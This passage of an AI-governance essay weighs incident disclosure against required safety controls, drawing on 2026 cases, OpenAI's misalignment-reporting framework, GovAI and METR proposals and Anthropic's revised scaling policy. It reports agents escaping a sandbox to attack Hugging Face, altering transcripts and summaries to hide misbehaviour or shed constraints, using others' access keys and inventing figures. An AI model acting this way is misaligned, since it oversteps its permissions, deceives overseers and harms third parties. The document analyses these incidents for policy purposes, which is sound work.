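OpenAI explained that the activity did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had reported before. This reasoning has some merit, because posts on an abandoned website do little direct harm, and a company that published every minor mistake by an agent could make the important ones harder to notice. But agents writing where they have no permission is a warning about containment, however unimportant the website. In the months before the Hugging Face breach, agents had also begun by leaving unauthorised messages in a place that seemed harmless. Earlier publication would have given other developers a reason to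 look for the same behaviour, although nobody can say whether it would have prevented the July attack.

The Business Times reports that OpenAI also acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties had made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. After the wiki report, OpenAI conceded in a post that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents (quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*).

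### Anthropic's disclosures

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). As at OpenAI, tests of hacking ability did real damage because the developer had not contained them properly.

The public learned of the earliest of these events about three months after it happened. The Indian Express lists Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among companies that reported incidents months after they happened.

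A long delay can result from a failure of either control or transparency. Anthropic's delay was mostly a monitoring failure if it discovered the breaches shortly before 30 July, and mostly a disclosure failure if it had known since April. To separate the two, an incident report needs to give the dates when the event happened, when the developer found out, and when it told the people affected. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach gives all three, and they show that late detection caused most of the delay.

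### OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment

On 16 September, less than two weeks after the wiki report, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary reporting process. It covers misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. This is broader than security breaches, so it could include a case like the wiki.

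OpenAI's reporting process starts when an employee flags a possible incident. Safety and alignment staff investigate and decide whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. It sets no timetable for complex cases, such as those that may require it to notify another company. A published report explains what happened, what harm it caused and how OpenAI discovered it, even if the company doesn't yet understand the cause.

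OpenAI had previously published such findings irregularly, often waiting until it had several to combine or until it released a new system card. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* sets out the first reports under the new process:

- An unreleased model edited the summaries it used to continue long tasks so as to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances of this.
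- GPT-5.6 Sol altered similar summaries during training in ways that hid mistakes or misaligned behaviour.
- A model looking for earnings figures used other people's access keys without permission. When it still could not get the figures, it invented them.
- A model uploaded its own file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source.
- Models used a software repository as a message board.
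- A group of agents shared files on a public website although their instructions allowed only local files.

The Indian Express dates the invented citation to October 2025 and the file sharing to April 2026. OpenAI therefore published the first incident about 11 months after it happened and the second about five months after. If OpenAI had known of both at the time and treated them as simple cases, it would have missed the new targets by a wide margin.

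The framework makes reporting easier for employees and sets a deadline for simple cases that outsiders can check, but the company still decides whether to publish. If the wiki incident happened again, an employee could flag it and the responsible staff could still conclude that the public didn't need to know. Complex cases have no deadline, though they may be the ones where outsiders most need a warning. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face breach would have gone into this slower track. A complex case may take months to investigate, but OpenAI admitted its role in July a day after discovering it, which suggests that a first notice can come much sooner.

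OpenAI warns that the reports describe individual instances and do not show how often models misbehave. For example, the 27 edited summaries would amount to a rate of 2.7% if they came from 1,000 tasks, but 0.0027% if they came from a million. A reader would also need to know how many tasks the monitors examined and what share of such edits they could detect. OpenAI also says the six cases do not cover everything it knew about or the full range of severity.

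### GovAI's criticism of reporting rules

Two days after OpenAI published its framework, the research organisation GovAI argued in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that incident reporting laws also have gaps. As evidence, it noted that the public learned of recent incidents through independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies that agents had attacked, even though several jurisdictions already had such laws.

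This inference needs some care because reports under these laws are often confidential, so a regulator may know about an incident long before the public does. For example, OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach. GovAI's evidence shows more clearly that the public has not been learning about incidents through legal reporting.

The Hugging Face breach supports the criticism more strongly. Californian officials said that it did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, which mostly depends on death, injury or enormous damage. That rule therefore did not require OpenAI to tell the state that hundreds of agents had attacked another company. EU law required neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers, and METR's investigation took place because OpenAI allowed it.

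GovAI makes seven recommendations, and the events of the summer show what most of them would change:

| Recommendation | Relevance to the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI might have had to report the warnings of May and June |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The Hugging Face agents were running in an internal evaluation |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | OpenAI would not have set the limits of METR's inquiry by itself |
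| Make agents easier to trace to their developer | Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Investigators relied on transcripts, some of which agents had altered |
| Try out safe harbours, which protect developers that report early and candidly | Developers would have less reason to fear legal consequences |
| Require plans for repairs, check them and share the lessons | Regulators would check repairs that were outside METR's remit |

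Most of these are transparency measures, but the last also supports control because someone would check whether the developer had repaired its safeguards. Near-miss reporting is valuable but the hardest to define. If developers had to report every blocked attempt to reach the internet, regulators could receive thousands of uninformative reports. A rule limited to attempts the developer considered serious might have missed the warning of 27 June, which OpenAI's staff did not consider serious enough to stop the run. Safe harbours could encourage early reports, but if they are too generous, a careless developer could escape the consequences of weak safeguards by reporting each failure promptly.

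METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. These cases show that OpenAI's breach was not a unique accident, but the count doesn't measure how common such behaviour is.

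### Inference from a biased sample

The incidents support the limited conclusion that each category can expose faults in the other. Outsiders learned about faults in control through disclosure. OpenAI's report revealed that staff had let a suspicious run continue, and METR's revealed that agents had falsified records. Monitoring also exposed faults in disclosure when OpenAI searched its old records and found incidents it had never reported. OpenAI then had to decide what to do about behaviour that fell short of a security breach.

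Ranking companies by the number of incidents they disclose would be a mistake. Suppose two developers each have 100 incidents in a year. One detects 80 and publishes half of them, or 40. The other detects 20 and publishes a quarter, or five. The first looks eight times worse, although its agents behaved no worse and it was better at both monitoring and disclosure.

The known cases are also skewed toward events that leave traces outside the developer. Hugging Face had staff who could detect an intrusion and reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events, and DSEwiki kept an edit history. When an agent sabotages a training run inside a company, outsiders have no comparable record to find. The bias is stronger for failures of transparency, because an incident that a developer successfully conceals never enters the sample. One therefore can't use these cases to decide whether control or transparency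 fails more often.

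## Can disclosure take the place of required controls?

Disclosure alone can't make a dangerous model safe. The developer has to add safeguards, either voluntarily or because someone with the power to require them has read the disclosure and done so. There is still a good case for requiring disclosure before requiring particular controls, because a government that knows little about frontier AI may choose the wrong ones.

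### The argument for disclosure first

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes this case in detail. The expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 wrote the report and calls its approach "trust but verify". It argues that policymakers should use what developers can tell them, because developers know more than anyone else about their models, but that independent people should be able to check it.

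AI-assisted scams have clearly harmed people already, whereas the evidence on AI-assisted biological attacks and loss of control is growing but incomplete. Experts' estimates of when these dangers could arrive range from months to decades. A government may require useless safeguards if it acts now, or act too late if it waits. Bommasani and colleagues propose easing this dilemma with rules that produce evidence, such as public reporting, incident reporting, and legal protection for outside researchers who test models.

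Disclosure rules are useful whichever experts are right about how close the danger is. If it is close, the reports give regulators warning and help them decide which safeguards to require, while companies have lost some time writing reports if it is remote. Bommasani and colleagues add that reporting costs companies fairly little because they already produce much of the information for their own use.

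Fixed rules can also become outdated quickly, whether they require safeguards or reports. SB 1047 covered only models that took more than a set amount of computing power to train, and SB 53 uses the same threshold for disclosure. In the months after SB 1047 was vetoed, developers improved their models by letting them compute for longer before answering, and it took less computing power to build a model of a given ability. A model below the threshold could therefore become as dangerous as those SB 1047 was meant to cover. This is an argument for rules that officials can update.

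Publication might also improve safeguards without further rules. If every developer has to describe its safeguards and outsiders check the descriptions, a company with weak safeguards will stand out. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to produce a "race to the top".

Some historical examples support compulsory disclosure. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they publicly emphasised uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Regulators might have acted sooner in both cases if they had known what the companies knew.

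Their success stories, though, are building codes, pesticide rules and seat belts, and in each case the government required particular protections. The United States has required seat belts in new cars since 1968, and the government estimates that they have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over the past four decades. A law that let carmakers leave out seat belts if they told buyers would probably have saved fewer lives.

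Bommasani and colleagues support disclosure as a first step towards better rules, but don't claim that it is enough. They warn of "transparency washing", in which people pursue transparency without achieving more substantive change, and recommend planning in advance how to analyse disclosures and act on them. They take no position on any particular bill.

### What disclosure leaves unchanged

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, truthfully reports that its hacking model could cause a blackout and that its filter stops only half of skilled attackers. Reporting this does not make the model any less dangerous. Under a law like SB 53, the state could not order a better filter unless Larkfield had promised one in its framework.

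The early internet shows that people can leave a known danger in place for a long time. Researchers had warned of security weaknesses well before 1988, when a graduate student's self-copying program infected 5% to 10% of all connected machines within a day. Bommasani and colleagues describe how policymakers kept responding to individual incidents instead of requiring structural repairs, until the weaknesses were too deeply embedded to remove easily. Publicizing the weaknesses more widely would have helped only if it had led someone to fix them.

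The danger of gathering evidence before requiring a safeguard depends on how bad the harm could be in the meantime. Suppose Larkfield's model creates a 2% yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, and a safeguard would halve that chance. If the government studies reports for two years before requiring the safeguard, the chance of an attack during those years is about 4% instead of 2%. Two extra percentage points might be acceptable if the harm were a wave of petty fraud that courts could remedy, but not if it were mass casualties. Waiting is easier to defend if the safeguard might prove useless, or if the government can require a cheap one in the meantime.

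### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic made a similar exchange in February 2026, when it replaced a promise to pause with promises to report. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary, and the company uses a separate document to comply with laws such as SB 53. The case shows what a developer gives up and gains when it relies more on disclosure, but it can't show what happens when a government replaces a legal duty.

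| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate safeguards | Pause training or delay release | No general promise to pause; promises to delay in two situations |
| Existing protections against misuse and theft | Required | Still required |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Expected for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Plans for better safeguards | Broad standards for future models | A public roadmap of goals that are not binding |
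| Overall risk | No regular report | A report every three to six months |
| Public review by outsiders | No comparable requirement | Required if a report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions |

Anthropic's two promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which it defines for now as those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has a significant lead with such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all its close rivals can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

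Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, because Anthropic would have no significant lead and could not say that all its rivals were safe. This may be the most dangerous of the three situations, and it is the one where the policy leaves Anthropic free to continue. Anthropic would still have to publish its reasoning, including how the comparison with rivals affected its decision, and its board would have to approve the report if that comparison played a major role.

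### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' replies

Anthropic now lists the safeguards that it thinks every developer should have, but says that it can't commit to all of them alone. Its main reason is that one company can't control the total risk. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

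Anthropic (2026) also says that its capability thresholds turned out to be much less clear than it had hoped. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, but such trials take so long that more powerful models appear before the results do. A company in this position has little evidence to persuade its rivals or a government to act.

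In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, credits the old policy with improving safeguards. Anthropic had said it needed strong protection against jailbreaks for requests about chemical and biological weapons. Achieving this required many teams to cooperate, including some with other priorities, and Karnofsky believes they would not have done so without something like the policy. This is evidence that a stated requirement can produce a safeguard when the company is able to meet it.

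The next level of safeguards would probably have required Anthropic to protect its model weights from state-backed thieves, perhaps within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He also thinks that rigid commitments can lead staff to follow the letter of a rule rather than its purpose, or take them away from more useful safety work.

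The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid finding danger. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that declaring a threshold crossed could have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. A company that only has to report a high risk has less to lose by admitting it. This is the best argument for replacing required controls with disclosure, since a strict rule is of little use if the company bound by it also decides whether it applies.

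But it is also an argument for having an outside party decide. Anthropic writes that the best way to implement its recommendations would probably be for third parties to oversee all frontier developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. In its policy, Anthropic therefore treats reporting as something one company can do without such oversight, not as a full replacement for it.

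Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, were critical at first but came to see the update more favourably. They welcome the reports, especially on internal models, and think it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain a promise it won't fulfil. They still think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and that a report in which Anthropic calls the risk too high but justifies release anyway would attract less attention. They add that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that it could have made further promises, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, without waiting for rivals.

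Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects more to the broken promise than to the new text. He accepts that the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. He notes that under the new policy Anthropic may cross the threshold first. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. Habryka nevertheless thinks that it was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it.

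This criticism applies to disclosure as well as control. A published promise helps readers predict what a company will do only if the company usually keeps its promises. If Anthropic can revise a pause commitment when it becomes burdensome, it can also revise a commitment to publish candid reports.

### What Anthropic has done since

Anthropic's record since February is mixed but better than its harshest critics feared. Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had met two of its roadmap goals by launching ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how different data retention policies could improve its safeguards. These steps show that the company followed its plan, but they don't yet make a model safer. Anthropic also clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. It later allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of its directors,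 to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

Anthropic has since used that freedom to delay the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks may not be long enough to meet that condition, but the delay shows that a company can still slow down after dropping a promise to pause. It does not show that Anthropic would do so again, because the policy did not require this delay or any future one.

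METR's public review of the August report also revealed that Anthropic's own summary understated how much AI was speeding up its research. The earlier promise to pause would not have produced that correction by itself. But METR could not make Anthropic change its plans, so the company still decided how to respond.

### How much companies promise and publish

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared 12 companies' safety frameworks with risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria, based on a framework by Campos and colleagues. For each of the 780 scores, they published their reasons, supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement.

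The median company scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34% under its earlier policy, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that adopted the highest-scoring practices on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Part of risk management | Median | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
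| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is largest in governance, where companies can copy established practices from other industries without waiting for new research. Most companies had nobody in a role like chief risk officer, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many also used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development, so an outsider could hardly tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

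These results are some evidence against a strong race to the top. The companies could read each other's frameworks, yet most had not adopted the best practices in them. But the frameworks were fairly new, and a practice that suits one company may not suit another. The scores also depend on the standard the assessors chose, so a company that manages risk in a different way could lose points for it. The assessors, Stelling and colleagues, work at SaferAI and include Campos. Their scores measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it.

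The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose about topics ranging from training data to how people use their models. Bommasani, who also works on the index, and his colleagues cite its 2024 edition, in which 14 developers scored on average 31% for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15% for disclosing their models' effects after release. In the 2025 edition, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, the average total score fell from 58 to about 40 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Some of the questions and companies had changed since the previous edition, which may explain part of the fall.

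A developer can disclose a great deal about weak safeguards, so IBM's score doesn't mean that its models are the safest. The low average suggests that voluntary disclosure does not steadily improve. This strengthens the case for compulsory disclosure and weakens the case for relying on disclosure instead of controls.

### Outside scorers can't see silent safeguards

Outsiders usually learn about a developer's internal safeguards only if the developer discloses them, so in most outside assessments a company that keeps a safeguard secret looks the same as one that doesn't have it.

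For a July 2025 indicator, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, looked at how seven companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, monitored and restricted their own models in case those models acted against them. It recorded "None found" for implemented safeguards at every company. It may be that none of the seven had such safeguards, or that some or all had them without disclosing them.

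The result also depends on how strict the scorer is. The institute recorded that OpenAI had no public plan, although OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed four possible measures, including human approval of a model's actions and logs that nobody can edit. OpenAI offered these as examples and did not commit to any particular one. A more lenient scorer might have counted the list as a plan.

How much an outsider can learn from a developer's silence about a safeguard depends on how often developers that have it publish the fact. Suppose 50 of 100 developers have the safeguard and 10 of those 50 say so publicly. Of the 90 silent developers, 40 (44%) have it, so an outsider who began with a 50% guess learns very little from a developer's silence. If 45 of the 50 had published, only 5 of the 55 silent developers (9%) would have the safeguard, and silence would be good evidence that a developer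 lacked it.

The same problem can make a disclosure law look more effective than it is. If a new law made all 50 developers publish, an outside scorer would count 50 safeguards instead of 10, although nobody had installed a new one. To find out whether the law had improved control, researchers would need evidence from before and after it that was independent of the companies' publications, such as inspections or tests of the safeguards.

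A law can reduce the problem by requiring an answer to a specific question, such as what share of internal use a developer monitors. A developer without monitoring would then have to admit it or lie. Someone with inside access would still have to check the answers, because outsiders may not be able to tell a false answer from a true one.

### The evidence from restaurant hygiene grades

Researchers can study the effects of disclosure more easily in restaurants, where inspectors measure hygiene and hospitals count the people who fall ill. In 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter grades based on their inspections and required them to display the grades where customers could see them.

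*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) became a leading example of disclosure that worked. Jin and Leslie found that after Los Angeles introduced hygiene grades for restaurants, inspection scores rose and customers began to respond to differences in hygiene. Comparing Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, they found that the grades cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. They argued that customers moving to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole improvement, so restaurants must have become cleaner too.

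Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined the fall in illness with more hospital data and official disease reports, and no longer found an effect from the grades. A very large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. They found the same apparent benefit when they applied the original method to other Southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading. Daniel Ho later became a senior adviser on the California Report.

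The re-analysis removes the best evidence that the grades kept people out of hospital, and it shows that better published scores don't establish that safety improved. It doesn't prove that the grades were useless, because restaurants may have become cleaner in ways that prevented too few serious illnesses to show up in the data.

Disclosure would probably work less well for frontier AI than for restaurants. A diner can understand a letter grade in a window and choose another restaurant, but few customers can judge a system card, and the people who might die in an AI-assisted attack may not be customers. Researchers also can't measure a disclosure law's effect by counting catastrophes before and after it, because they hope there will be none. Even if the original Los Angeles result held, it would not show that disclosure can replace control, because the city's inspectors could close a dangerous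 restaurant whatever its customers thought.

### Do strong controls make disclosure unnecessary?

Safeguards that stopped every attack and every unauthorised action would protect people even if nobody outside the company knew about them. In practice, someone has to establish that a developer's safeguards are that good, and the developer's own confidence is not enough. OpenAI, for example, believed its sandbox was sound before its agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face.

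Aviation has strict safety rules but also depends on incident reporting. Bommasani and colleagues mention that NASA collects confidential reports of safety incidents for the US Federal Aviation Administration. These reports can reveal problems that the rules did not prevent. This example supports sharing information with a trusted body, but not necessarily publishing it.

In September 2026, Cotra, who works with METR but was giving her own views, argued that outside investigators should work like scientists, testing a range of possible explanations and publishing as much of their evidence as they can. She wants this because she thinks shared safety standards depend on public evidence.

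Cotra expects companies to learn from what their competitors publish. Researchers already read rivals' papers and system cards to see how those companies train and monitor models, but they seldom find enough detail to copy a method. Private exchanges between competitors are socially and legally difficult, and attempts to arrange them have not gone well. Publication also brings in scientists who could suffer from a catastrophe but would gain much less from faster progress than company employees would. It also lets everyone judge the evaluators, so a company can't easily get away with hiring a friendly one.

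The best objection is that confidential inspection could provide much of this at less risk. Government inspectors could see everything, order fixes and pass on useful methods to other developers without telling the public. Nuclear power stations, for instance, do not publish details of their defences against attackers. Publishing evidence about automated research could also show rivals how to go faster, as Anthropic argued when defending its redactions, and nobody can make a published method secret again.

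This objection is convincing for some details, such as exactly what a monitor looks for or how a company uses AI to speed up training. Bommasani and colleagues recommend telling the people who can fix a specific weakness about it before publishing it, although they reject secrecy as a general defence. Cotra also accepts limits on disclosure. METR's report on the Hugging Face breach explained its methods but did not include the investigators' prompts or code.

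The objection is weaker against publishing a safeguard's test methods and results. Larkfield could disclose that outsiders planted 100 harmful actions and its monitor caught 90, along with the false-alarm rate and how the outsiders chose the actions, without revealing what triggers an alert. Confidential inspectors would also need a standard to apply, and researchers have not yet agreed on one for loss of control. Secret inspections might work well once researchers had agreed on good methods, but they would make that agreement harder to reach.

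Some controls already depend on what rivals disclose. Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost, but only when it has strong evidence that the competitor has implemented it. Its promise to delay until its safeguards are as good as its rivals' also depends on strong evidence about theirs. If rivals kept their safeguards secret, Anthropic might never have to match them or delay.
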